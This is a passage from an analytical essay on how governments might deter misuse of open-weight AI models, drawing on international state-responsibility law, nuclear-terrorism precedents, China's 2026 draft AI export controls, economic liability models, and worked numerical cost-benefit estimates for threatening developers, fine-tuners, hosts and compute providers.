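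Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that the United States blacklisted in November, had less protection. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that American investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Singaporean officials joined the Americans in inspecting the company. Nvidia and Singapore had therefore put pressure on Megaspeed well over a year before the blacklisting. A partner is a good target when its host country is willing to help the deterrer.

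### When a state answers for private conduct

The usual legal starting point for blaming the home state itself is a set of articles drawn up by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Under them, a state is responsible for an act that counts as its own and breaches an international obligation. A private company's act doesn't normally count as the state's, even if the state licensed or subsidised the company.

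The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) treat private conduct as an act of the state when someone acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8). The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court held that the rebels' abuses were not acts of the United States unless it had effective control of the operations in which they took place. By that standard, subsidies and official praise for open-source AI would not make Moonshot's releases acts of the Chinese state.

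Article 16 covers a state that helps another state commit a wrongful act, but not one that helps a private criminal. The helper must know the circumstances of the act, and the act must also be unlawful if the helper commits it. Under the official commentary, restated in the United Nations' *Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act*, the helper must also give its aid "with a view to" the wrong.

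A third rule comes from the ICJ's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), which held Albania responsible after two British destroyers struck mines in its waters in October 1946. Forty-five sailors and officers died, according to the court's summary of the case. The Allies had swept the channel in 1944 and checked it in 1945. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court inferred from circumstantial evidence that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge.

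Albania should have announced the minefield and warned the approaching ships. IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016) reproduces the principle behind this duty, that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The Soviet judge dissented, objecting to condemning a state on probabilities. Collecting from a state can be as hard as collecting from an anonymous fine-tuner. The court later ordered Albania to pay about £844,000, and Albania didn't settle the debt until the 1990s.

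| Rule | What the injured state must show | A case involving weights that might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, direction or control | The developer acted on the state's orders or under its control | A ministry orders a company to carry out a cyberattack with its model |
| Aid to another state's wrong | The helper knew of the wrong and meant to assist it | A government gives a hacking model to another government for an attack on hospitals |
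| Knowingly allowing harmful use of territory | The state knew and failed to take steps open to it | A government ignores a detailed report that attackers are using an inference host in its country |

An ordinary open release fits none of these well. Albania knew about a particular minefield on a route ships were using, whereas a government that permits a release usually knows only that some downloader may commit a crime. The territorial link is also weak, because a Chinese developer can upload weights to an American repository and a criminal in a third country can download and run them at home. No widely accepted rule forbids publishing weights.

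States also disagree about how far the Corfu Channel duty applies online. In 2015 a group of UN experts recommended, as a voluntary norm, that states not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. Britain, which won the Corfu Channel case, has since said that state practice doesn't yet establish a specific binding duty of this kind in cyberspace.

Even proving that a state is responsible wouldn't entitle a deterrer to punish it. The responsible state must stop the wrong and repair the damage. If it refuses, the injured state may take proportionate countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps to make it comply. A government doesn't need this justification to refuse to sell chips, unless a treaty requires the sale. It can therefore put a good deal of pressure on a home state without proving that any of the three rules is met.

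### The nuclear precedent

The most developed proposals for holding a source state accountable concern nuclear terrorism. Terrorists would struggle to make plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so they would probably have to be given it by a state or steal it from one. Robert Gallucci, who led American negotiations with North Korea in 1994, proposed in *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2006) that the United States consider threatening retaliation against the source state even if the transfer was unintentional. Caitlin Talmadge's *Deterring a Nuclear 9/11* (2007) and Michael Miller's *Nuclear Attribution as Deterrence* (2007) considered how such threats could use nuclear forensics, which traces material by its physical and chemical properties.

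The threat of retaliation is meant to make states guard their nuclear material better. Suppose stronger security would cost a state $200 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a theft leading to a nuclear attack from 0.5% to 0.1%. If the state expects retaliation after an attack to cost it $100 billion, the security saves it an expected $400 million a year, so it has good reason to pay. If it thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the United States would retaliate, the expected saving falls to $40 million a year, which is less than the security costs.

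A source state that was only careless has good reason to doubt the threat. Russia and Pakistan, two of the countries that most worried American officials, have nuclear weapons. Attacking either over a theft it hadn't wanted would risk a nuclear war and kill people who had nothing to do with the theft.

The threat of retaliation could also lead a state to hide a theft. The state that lost the material knows what is missing and who had access to it, so its help might allow investigators to recover the material before anyone uses it. A deterrer could make concealment less likely by promising leniency to states that report quickly, though that would weaken the incentive to prevent the theft.

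The comparison fits the theft of a closed model fairly well, because its developer and home state can guard the weights, but it fits open-weight models badly. Their developers publish the weights on purpose, so there is no security to improve and no stolen copy to recover.

Identifying the source state is also harder. If a French fine-tuner modifies a Chinese model, an American company hosts it and a Brazilian uses it for fraud, then China, France and the United States each had some power over the supply. A cyberattack often leaves no evidence of which model the attacker used. Many countries permit open releases, including the United States, where OpenAI and Amazon have published weights. If the United States held China answerable for every crime committed with Kimi K3, China could hold the United States answerable for every crime committed with gpt-oss. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source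 AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that restricting supply by controlling a few chokepoints works poorly when developers in many countries keep adapting one another's models.

### Whether the home state could comply

Pressure on a state works only if that state can control the people causing the harm. In *Triadic Deterrence* (2012), Boaz Atzili and Wendy Pearlman examine Israel's attempts to make neighbouring states restrain armed groups on their territory. They argue that success depends more on the strength of the targeted regime than on the military balance between the two states. Syria's unstable governments of the 1960s backed Palestinian raids despite Israeli reprisals, while Hafez al-Assad's stronger regime later kept the border largely quiet.

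A weak government may lack the police, territorial control or public support to act, and punishment can weaken it further. In December 1968, Israeli commandos destroyed about a dozen airliners at Beirut's airport in response to an attack on an Israeli plane by Palestinian militants. Lebanon didn't suppress the Palestinian groups, and less than a year later it signed an agreement that let them operate from its territory.

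China's government is strong enough to control its leading developers, which are large and easy to find, and it already reviews their models before a public launch in China. But it is also strong enough to retaliate, which makes American threats less credible. A poor country where an anonymous fine-tuner lives could hardly resist American sanctions, but it may have nobody able to find the fine-tuner. Technical help for its police would probably do more good than a threat.

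Even the Chinese government can't withdraw K3's weights, but a deterrer could reasonably ask it for tests before the next release or for action against a named customer of a Chinese host.

### Why Beijing moved to control exports

By July 2026, the US and Chinese governments were both reportedly considering limits on Chinese models. On 21 July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against laboratories that had built models on "theft". Beijing's plans were still vague. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) reported discussions about restricting foreign access to advanced models, making the theft or leak of Chinese AI technology a national security offence, and limiting start-up funding.

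On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry published a draft that proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The public had until 15 November to comment, but exporters had to start registering transfers at once, stating who would receive the technology, in which country and for what use.

The draft restricts exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion, so a successor would probably need a licence. But models already public are exempt, and future open releases would get licences automatically. In answers published by 凤凰网, the ministry said exporters in such cases could essentially report a transfer and go ahead. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration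 for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

The draft has large gaps as a safeguard against misuse. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which the company compares to much larger models, falls far below the threshold. The draft also exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The situation closest to Corfu Channel is a Chinese inference host knowingly serving foreign attackers, which these export rules wouldn't cover, though other Chinese laws might.

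American threats probably didn't prompt the policy. Chinese officials had been talking with companies since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, weeks before Bessent spoke. The United States may still have had some influence, because Washington was already considering blacklisting DeepSeek that month. It had also just restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, which gave Beijing an example to copy.

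The draft's content also suggests that China was acting in its own interests. Washington was complaining about copied models and smuggled chips, and restricting exports of Chinese technology addresses neither complaint. The state-run newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes proposed bans on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve Chinese defence and government. It presents the revision as a way to keep core technologies in the country.

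Parts of the draft would also protect foreigners. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. The ministry said that such tools could threaten "common human security" if non-state groups obtained them, and that the rules weren't aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the hacking ability of models such as Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing.

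Fear of blame may have played a part too. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the advisory firm Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast in July that Beijing was balancing competitiveness, security and control. Part of the security worry, she said, was that somebody might use a Chinese model to attack other countries and make China look irresponsible. If so, the prospect of foreign anger was already having some deterrent effect, even though nobody had made a specific threat about misuse.

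Schaefer guessed that Beijing might let foreigners use a new model online immediately but delay the weights until the model had passed a security assessment. The October draft doesn't clearly impose this delay, since licences for open releases are automatic, but the ministry could later add a test through the same licensing system. Schaefer warned that the ministry has been slow to approve exports in the past and has no settled definition of safe AI, so officials might stop approving releases.

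A delay for testing would serve American security without requiring Beijing to give in to a threat. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI, where they could discuss the delay, and a channel for reporting incidents. Washington could use that channel to name a Chinese host and the attackers using it. Such specific notice is important under Corfu Channel, and once Beijing received it, it could no longer say it didn't know.

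## Setting the penalty and dividing it among the links

The penalty has to be large enough to change the threatened party's behaviour, but not so large that the party also gives up useful work. If several parties contributed to the harm, the deterrer also has to decide how to divide the penalty among them. Economists have modelled both problems for gun makers, banks, online platforms and AI companies, but most of their models rely on someone in the chain charging a price.

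### How large a penalty must be

If the deterrer caught every offender, a penalty equal to the harm would be enough. Since many offenders escape, the penalty has to make up for the cases in which they do:

penalty = harm ÷ chance of catching the offender

If an offender causes $10 million of harm and has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty should be $50 million. The offender then expects to pay 20% of $50 million, or $10 million, which equals the harm. The ratio of the penalty to the harm, here five, is the *penalty multiplier*.

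Each party's penalty should be the harm its own breach added, divided by its own chance of getting caught. A local repository that the deterrer has a 95% chance of catching should pay about $10.5 million for $10 million of harm. Raising the fine to $50 million because other people in the chain are hard to find would punish the repository for their anonymity.

The formula fails when a party is judgment-proof, like the earlier fine-tuner with $20,000, because a larger fine doesn't raise what it expects to pay. It also fails when a company can pay for the harm but not the multiplied penalty. If the company has $30 million and a 20% chance of getting caught, it expects to lose at most $6 million, so it will still make a release that earns it $7 million and does $10 million of harm. Better detection would help, because at a 50% chance of getting caught, the right penalty would fall to $20 million,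 which the company could pay.

### Making the supplier pay what the user can't

The deterrer can also charge the unpaid part to somebody further up the chain. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) analyzes when this helps, with guns as the main example. In its model, competing manufacturers sell a product that can injure outsiders. Manufacturers can add safety features that buyers can see, and buyers can use the product carefully. If buyers can pay for every injury they cause, only the buyers should be liable, because they will then take care, pay extra for safer products, and buy only as many as are worth the risk.

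Hay and Spier find that if buyers can't pay for all the harm they cause, they should pay as much as they can and the manufacturer should pay the rest. If a buyer with $100 causes a $300 injury, the manufacturer would owe $200. The manufacturer would then add whatever safety features are worth their cost and raise its price to cover the payments it expects to make. The buyer would still be too careless, with only $100 at stake, but the higher price would stop people from buying too many dangerous products.

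This result depends on buyers being equally dangerous. Hay and Spier give an example in which a product costs $10 to make, 99% of buyers are harmless, and 1% each cause $300 of harm that they can't pay for. The harmless buyers value the product at $12.99 and the dangerous ones at $310.01. If the manufacturer is liable, it has to charge $13 to cover the average harm of $3, so every harmless buyer leaves. The price then rises to $310, and only the dangerous buyers remain. For every 100 potential buyers, the net benefit to society falls from about $296 to one cent.

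If dangerous buyers care more about price than other buyers do, a price increase drives them away first. But hackers who expect to steal a lot of money probably care less about price than students do, so an inference host that raised its prices to cover its liability could lose the students and keep the hackers.

Hay and Spier leave open how far up a chain liability should go, because their model has only one supplier. They give the example of Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a bomb made from fertilizer and diesel fuel and carried in a rented truck. They ask whether the fertilizer maker, the fuel company and the truck company should all have been responsible.

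### When liability for financiers backfires

Making a richer party pay for harm can make the poorer one less careful. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) models a company that can't pay for the pollution it might cause, a lender that finances it, and a potential victim. Holding the lender fully liable can lead to more accidents, because the lender raises its interest rate, which gives the company less reason to be careful.

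Making a lender liable for a borrower's accidents can lead the borrower to take less care. Suppose a company will earn $3 million if it avoids an accident, and its owner will be left with nothing if it doesn't. The lender charges $1 million, so the owner keeps $2 million if there is no accident. A precaution that costs $100,000 and cuts the chance of an accident by ten percentage points is worth $200,000 to the owner, who buys it. If the law makes the lender liable and the lender raises its charge to $2.5 million, the owner keeps only $500,000. The same precaution is then worth $50,000, so the owner skips it.

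Pitchford found that the best rule is partial lender liability or, equivalently, a requirement that owners invest a minimum amount of their own money. In a reply to critics, Pitchford (2001) accepted that deep pockets and a creditor's bargaining power soften the harmful effect of full lender liability. Maeda (2003) noted that later models had reached opposite conclusions about whether lender liability causes accidents, and argued that the same rule can lead to more than one stable outcome. Pitchford's result is therefore a reason for caution about full liability, but it doesn't show that full liability will always backfire.

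Investors in a small AI company resemble Pitchford's lender, but a compute provider paid in advance does not, because its customer pays the same amount whether or not an accident follows.

Feess and Hege, in *Environmental Harm and Financial Responsibility*, instead propose requiring risky companies to have insurance or a lender's guarantee that covers the damage they might do, which gives the insurer or lender a reason to monitor them. A government could require this of inference hosts, though Hay and Spier point out that an insurer who can't tell dangerous customers from safe ones will charge everyone the average price and drive some of the safe ones away.

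### When a platform should pay

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that charges companies to reach its users. Some companies are harmful, and the platform can spend money to find and block them. The platform doesn't need to be liable if harmful companies can pay for all the damage they do. Otherwise, a platform with no liability will take their money and not look for them.

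The right amount of liability can still be less than the full unpaid harm. Suppose a harmful company gains $30 each time it deals with a user and has a 50% chance of causing $100 of harm. A safe company gains $20 and has a 10% chance of causing the same harm. Neither can pay damages. The platform charges both $20, the most a safe company will pay.

Each dealing with a harmful company costs society $20, the $50 of expected harm minus the company's $30 gain. A fully liable platform would collect $20 and expect to pay $50. Because it would lose $30, more than society does, it would spend too much on finding harmful companies. If it owed only $80 for each $100 of harm, it would expect to pay $40 and lose $20, the same as society.

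The platform's extra loss under full liability equals the $10 that the harmful company would have kept. Hua and Spier count that $10 as a benefit to society. A deterrer dealing with people who sell abuse models has no reason to count it, and if the $10 is left out, full liability is correct in this example.

A liable platform can also drive out harmful companies it cannot detect by raising its price, if those companies are less willing to pay than safe ones. The platform needs less liability when users understand the risk and choose whether to deal with each company, because danger already reduces what they will pay. This argument for less liability does not apply to the colleague in the image-abuse case, who had no such choice.

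Zennyo (2023) reached a less favourable result in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* In that model, platform liability makes sellers invest less in safety and may leave consumers better or worse off.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a base developer and a specialist company that adapts its model. In the simplest version, the developer raises the model's safety from zero to some level, and the specialist can then raise it further. Each pays a cost equal to the square of its own improvement. The two companies share the product's revenue, which equals its final safety level. The table assumes that each gets half.

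| Minimum safety required by law | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.50 from the developer and 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.49 lowers safety from the 0.50 that the companies would have reached without it. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever the developer does, so it stops spending on safety. The specialist then does all the work, stops at the legal minimum, and still makes a tiny profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind reduces safety however the companies divide the revenue, provided each gets a share. A minimum at or above the level they would have reached anyway can't have this effect.

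Requirements on both companies raise both safety and profits. The companies can't get the same result through an informal promise, because without a legal requirement the specialist would gain by cutting its spending once the developer had invested.

### What changes when the weights are free

| Model | What it assumes | What happens with free weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hay and Spier | The manufacturer can raise its price to cover liability | The price stays at zero, so the developer can only add safeguards, withhold the model or bear the cost |
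| Pitchford | A lender finances the risky party and can charge it more | A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model at home doesn't need a lender |
| Hua and Spier | The platform charges companies for access | A repository that charges uploaders nothing can't drive harmful ones away by raising its price |
| Laufer and colleagues | The companies share revenue, the specialist can't reduce safety, and both obey the law or leave the market | A malicious fine-tuner pays the developer nothing, removes safeguards and ignores the law |

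In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule for specialists can reduce the developer's safety effort only if the developer shares in the revenue from the specialist's product. Without that revenue, the developer spends nothing on safety even when there is no rule. Any safety work by the developer then has to come from a rule that applies to it or from concern for its reputation, which the model leaves out.

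The models fit paid services better. An inference host charges its customers, and a developer such as Moonshot may share a cloud company's revenue. A deterrer can apply the models to those businesses with some confidence, but shouldn't assume that liability will spread the same way through a chain of free downloads.

### Why hosts remove too much

A repository earns $1,000 from hosting a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 million of harm. If the repository is fully liable, hosting the model costs it an expected $10,000, so it removes the model even if the model is worth $50,000 to users. Society then loses $41,000, which is the $51,000 of combined benefits to users and the repository minus the $10,000 of expected harm.

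The repository bears all of the harm but receives very little of the benefit, so it may block too much. Hua and Spier's platform is less likely to do this because its fee captures everything a safe company gains. They find that when a platform sometimes blocks safe companies by accident, its liability should if anything be higher, since the lost fees discourage it from checking. A free repository has the opposite problem, because it gives up only $1,000 when its users give up $50,000.

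Cutting liability to 5% of the harm would reduce the repository's expected cost to $500, so the repository would keep the model. But it would also keep an equally risky model worth only $2,000 to users, at a net loss to society of $7,000. No flat discount can make the repository keep only the first model, because its own gain and risk are the same for both.

A negligence rule can separate them. A court could ask whether a reasonable host would have kept this model after a sensible check, given its value to users. A host that spent $300 on the check and passed this test would owe nothing and still make $700. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability for AI developers partly because negligence gives more weight to benefits to other people. But courts have to estimate those benefits, and a nervous host may still remove the model if it can't predict what a court will decide.

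### Ways to divide the bill

Under *joint liability*, victims can collect the full damages from any responsible party. That party can then seek *contribution*, meaning repayment of the others' shares. Under *shares by fault*, each party owes only its own share, and victims lose the share of any party that can't pay.

In the table, a hacking tool built from an open model causes $10 million of damage. A court finds the fine-tuner 60% at fault, the developer 30% and the host 10%. The fine-tuner has only $20,000, but the other two can pay.

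| Rule | Developer bears | Host bears | Fine-tuner bears | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability, if the victims sue the host and it seeks contribution | $3m | $6.98m | $0.02m | $10m |
| Joint liability, with the missing share divided by fault | About $7.5m | About $2.5m | $0.02m | $10m |
| Shares by fault | $3m | $1m | $0.02m | $4.02m |
| Shares by fault, with a safe harbour that protects the host | $3m | $0 | $0.02m | $3.02m |
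| All liability placed on the developer | $10m | $0 | $0 | $10m |

Ordinary joint liability compensates the victims, but a host that was 10% at fault pays almost 70% of the bill. If the developer were abroad and refused to pay, the host would bear nearly all of it. Hosts that expect this will remove even more models. Dividing liability by fault is fairer to the host but may deter it too little. For example, a host that saves $500,000 by not screening uploads won't start screening them to avoid a 4% share of $10 million, which is $400,000.

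For compensation, dividing the missing share among the careless parties according to their fault is a reasonable compromise, because the victims did nothing wrong. Any penalty above the victims' loss should fall only on the party that committed the breach, because it punishes that particular breach and depends on how likely the deterrer was to catch that party.

### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* protects a party from liability if it takes certain steps, such as removing a file promptly after a complaint. A host can then keep ordinary models without fearing a $10 million claim. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, can protect a platform that didn't know it was hosting illegal material.

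Protecting hosts only while they are unaware of illegal material can discourage them from looking for it. Hua and Spier quote the economists Yassine Lefouili and Leonardo Madio, who found that EU safe harbours create "perverse incentives for platforms not to monitor online activity". The Digital Services Act tries to limit this problem by stating that a platform doesn't lose its protection merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal material. A safe harbour for model repositories could go further by requiring them to search for models advertised for abuse and block known copies.

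Complaints can also lead hosts to remove too many models. If a complaint exposes the host in the earlier example to an expected $10,000 of liability, the host will remove a model that earns it $1,000 without checking whether the complaint is true. American copyright law lets an uploader dispute a complaint, lets the host restore the file, and makes people liable for knowingly false complaints. Repositories would need similar rules, with an exception that keeps the worst abuse models offline during a dispute.

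### Nuclear law's single responsible party

Nuclear law goes further than either form of shared liability. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if it was not at fault, and victims generally can't claim from the companies that designed or supplied the plant. Lawyers call this *channelling*. The operator must have insurance or other financial security, and countries can cap the amount it owes. The operator can recover money from a supplier only if their contract allows it, or from an individual who caused the damage on purpose. These rules cover accidents, not the responsibility of states for stolen nuclear material.

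Channelling spares victims from working out which of many suppliers was at fault, and spares suppliers from each insuring against the same accident. It works because a plant has one licensed operator, who controls it continuously and can't hide it. An open-weight model has no such operator. Its developer is easy to identify but loses control at release to the people who run the model, who may be anonymous and poor.

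*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a proposal posted on an online forum in July 2026, would make whoever runs a model liable for what it does. Google would be liable for Kimi if it hosted the model, and a private person would be liable for a copy of DeepSeek run at home. The proposal covers criminal as well as civil liability, which several commenters thought went too far. One also warned that it would encourage developers to publish their riskiest weights, because someone else would be liable for them. The proposal's author replied that business customers might prefer to pay for a closed model and leave the risk with its developer.

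The commenter's objection is strong for free releases. A criminal who runs a model at home is already liable and often can't pay, so the proposal would relieve the developer without doing much more to deter the criminal. Channelling suits inference hosts better because, like plant operators, they control the machines, know their customers and could buy insurance. But a developer that skipped its safety tests should still face a separate penalty for that breach.

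### Whether thresholds keep open models behind the frontier

Some proposed laws would make developers liable for other people's misuse only when a model exceeds a cost or computing threshold like those in SB 1047. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that exempting smaller models creates a "regulatory cliff", where a developer who crosses the threshold goes from no extra liability to a large and uncertain amount. Open developers can't reduce that liability by monitoring customers and cutting off access, as closed developers can, so they have a reason to publish only weaker models. Users and businesses would then depend on a few companies for the best models.

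The commentary points out that OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5, and that Meta delayed its largest open model. Legal thresholds may not have caused either decision, since both companies also had commercial reasons to keep their best models closed.

The argument is persuasive about uncertainty. A developer that can't find out what would protect it may keep a useful model private, much as a nervous host removes one. But a threshold can trigger a duty to test the model instead of unlimited liability, and a developer that does the tests properly and acts on the results can get a safe harbour. The commentary accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside tests before release, shared results and a documented decision to publish. Ramakrishnan's worry that liability alone discourages developers from investigating risks is another reason to require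 the tests directly.

In August 2025, the commentary said that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. GLM-5.3's results in attack tests have since weakened that claim, and open models have stayed within months of the best closed ones. But the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so we can infer little from them about how American developers would respond to an American liability law.

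## Working through a full decision with numbers

A deterrer can combine most of the earlier steps in one estimate for each party it might threaten:

net benefit = H × s × r × (1 − d) − K

H is the expected harm if the deterrer does nothing, s is the share of that harm the party would prevent by complying, r is the chance that the threat changes the party's conduct, and d is the displacement rate. K is the cost of enforcement plus losses to lawful users. The two cases below use invented figures, with amounts in millions of dollars.

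### Where the inputs come from

To estimate the harm that AI adds to an attack, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success. They then subtract the same product for attacks without AI. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, each success does $2 million of damage, and a model raises the chance of success from 5% to 10%. Then

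H = 1,000 × (0.10 − 0.05) × $2 million = $100 million.

If an attack has several stages and all of them must work, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If either of two routes is enough, the chance is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so routes that work 30% and 20% of the time give 44%, not 50%. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative. They use a figure of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime losses, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so an estimate of H could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

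The chance r should count only changes that the threat causes, so a host that already screens its customers adds nothing to r. Economists call effects that would have happened anyway deadweight, and they can be large. The 2008 *Additionality Guide* from English Partnerships, then England's regeneration agency, reports an estimate that 83% of the effect of general business support was deadweight.

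K has to include losses to people who defend computer systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long attackers and defenders take to find a substitute when a developer withholds an AI model. With the paper's illustrative rates, well-resourced attackers take 1.05 years on average and defenders take 1.43. After one year, about 61% of those attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute, so withholding the model would hold back a larger share of defenders than of well-resourced attackers. It would still hold back casual criminals, who have few other sources. The deterrer therefore needs a higher d for organised gangs than for amateurs.

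Fines don't belong in K. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British Treasury's guide to appraising public projects, treats a fine as a transfer, because the government gains what the offender loses. The guide normally counts only effects on people living in the United Kingdom. A deterrer that follows this practice will leave foreign users out of K and should then leave foreign victims out of H.

### Case one: a foreign developer and an anonymous fine-tuner

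A foreign developer is about to publish a model, and its own tests show that a hostile fine-tuner could turn the model into a hacking tool. The deterrer expects somebody to do this anonymously. A domestic inference host would probably run the tool for customers, and a domestic compute provider would rent machines to others who use it. The deterrer has to decide now whom to threaten. In this example, H is 100.

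| Party | s | r | d | Harm prevented | K | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuner | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Host | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 19.2 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Compute provider | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.7 | 6 | 8.7 |

The developer and the fine-tuner could each stop 90% of the harm, but neither has much to fear from this deterrer. The host will probably obey, though many of the customers it turns away will run the tool somewhere else. The compute provider can detect only the larger users, but those users will have more trouble finding other machines.

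Punishing the fine-tuner, the most culpable party, has the lowest net benefit. Punishing the host has the highest, mainly because the deterrer can reach the host.

The developer's figure applies only before release. Once the weights are public, s falls to almost zero for this model, so threatening to punish the developer over it would cost 2 and prevent almost nothing.

### How easily the ranking changes

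The host leads the compute provider by only 0.5, so small errors matter.

| Assumption | Developer | Fine-tuner | Host | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 4.3 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Host displacement is 0.8 | 4.3 | 2.6 | −0.4 | 8.7 |
| Every displacement rate is 0.2 higher | 2.5 | 1.7 | −0.4 | 4.5 |
| H is 50 | 1.15 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.35 |
| H is 200 | 10.6 | 6.2 | 28.4 | 23.4 |

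*The Green Book* recommends calculating *switching values*, the points at which a change in one input would reverse the decision. The compute provider becomes a better target than the host once the host's displacement rate, d, passes 0.61, barely above the assumed 0.6. Threatening the host stops being worthwhile when d reaches about 0.79. Nobody has measured d for open-weight models well enough to tell 0.6 from 0.8. It could exceed 1, and at 1.1 threatening the host would cause net damage of 14.8.

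A deterrer with these figures can't be sure that the host is the best target. It can be more confident that the compute provider is worth including, because the provider's result is positive in every row.

Some inputs should change together. If the chance that the foreign developer complies doubles to 0.2, the harm prevented doubles to 12.6. But lawful users lose something only when the developer complies, so K should rise as well. If K also doubles, the net benefit is 8.6, instead of the 10.6 it would be with K unchanged.

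Simulating thousands of combinations of inputs still requires judgment. Commey compared four release policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, under three sets of 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. How often each policy performed best depended strongly on the ranges chosen for the inputs. A claim that a penalty "works in 80% of simulations" therefore means little unless the deterrer publishes and explains the ranges.

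### Threatening the host and the compute provider together

If the two measures work independently, together they prevent

100 × [1 − (1 − 0.192) × (1 − 0.147)] = 31.1.

Threatening both parties prevents 31.1 of harm at a combined cost of 16. The net benefit is 15.1, which is better than threatening either party alone. Adding the host's 19.2 to the compute provider's 14.7 would give 33.9, which counts 2.8 of harm twice. Once the host is under threat, also threatening the compute provider prevents another 11.9 at a cost of 6. This adds a net benefit of 5.9, less than the 8.7 in the first table for threatening the compute provider alone.

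If the compute provider catches only people the host would have stopped anyway, the two measures together prevent 19.2 and net 3.2, and the deterrer should threaten the host alone. The measures could also reinforce each other. Customers the host rejects may try to rent machines, and the compute provider may turn some of them away. If that lowers the host's displacement rate to 0.5, the two measures prevent 35.2 and net 19.2.

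### Case two: a domestic developer

Now suppose the same developer is based in the deterrer's own country. It has offices, staff and customers there, so r rises to 0.8. K rises to 20, because a developer that complies may delay the model or remove abilities that lawful users want. With s and d unchanged, the net benefit is

100 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 − 20 = 30.4.

This result is much less fragile than the host's in case one. With K at 20, the threat is worth making as long as r is above about 0.32. With r at 0.8, K could rise to 50 before the threat did more harm than good.

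The developer's location also affects whether to threaten the others. Threatening the developer prevents 50.4 of expected harm and leaves 49.6. If the measures are independent, threatening the host as well would prevent 9.5 at a cost of 10, a net loss of about 0.5. Threatening the compute provider would prevent 7.3 at a cost of 6, a small gain. A deterrer that copied its policy on hosts from case one would burden the hosts' customers for no net benefit.

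### Culpability as a limit

The calculation does not distinguish a threat against an innocent company from any other threat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001), H. L. A. Hart defended a limit much like Gewirth's. He held that the good effects of punishment justify having it, but that separate principles forbid punishing the innocent or punishing the guilty too harshly. The deterrer can use the net benefits to choose among culpable parties and to decide which regulations are worth adopting, but not to establish that a party is guilty.

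| Party and conduct | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that published despite its own test results | May be punished | May be punished |
| Developer that tested properly and acted on the results | Regulate future releases | Regulate future releases |
| Fine-tuner who built the tool for crime | May be punished | May be punished |
| Host that ignored a detailed report | May be punished | May be punished |
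| Host that had no warning | Regulate, by requiring it to screen customers | Leave alone |
| Compute provider that knew nothing | Regulate, by requiring customer checks | Regulate lightly, since the gain is small |
| Compute provider that rented out a few hours for a fine-tune too small to notice | Leave alone | Leave alone |

"May be punished" assumes that the party broke a law already in force, and it doesn't mean that the deterrer must punish. For the fine-tuner, a net benefit of 2.6 is still a gain, and the case for punishment is stronger than for any other party.

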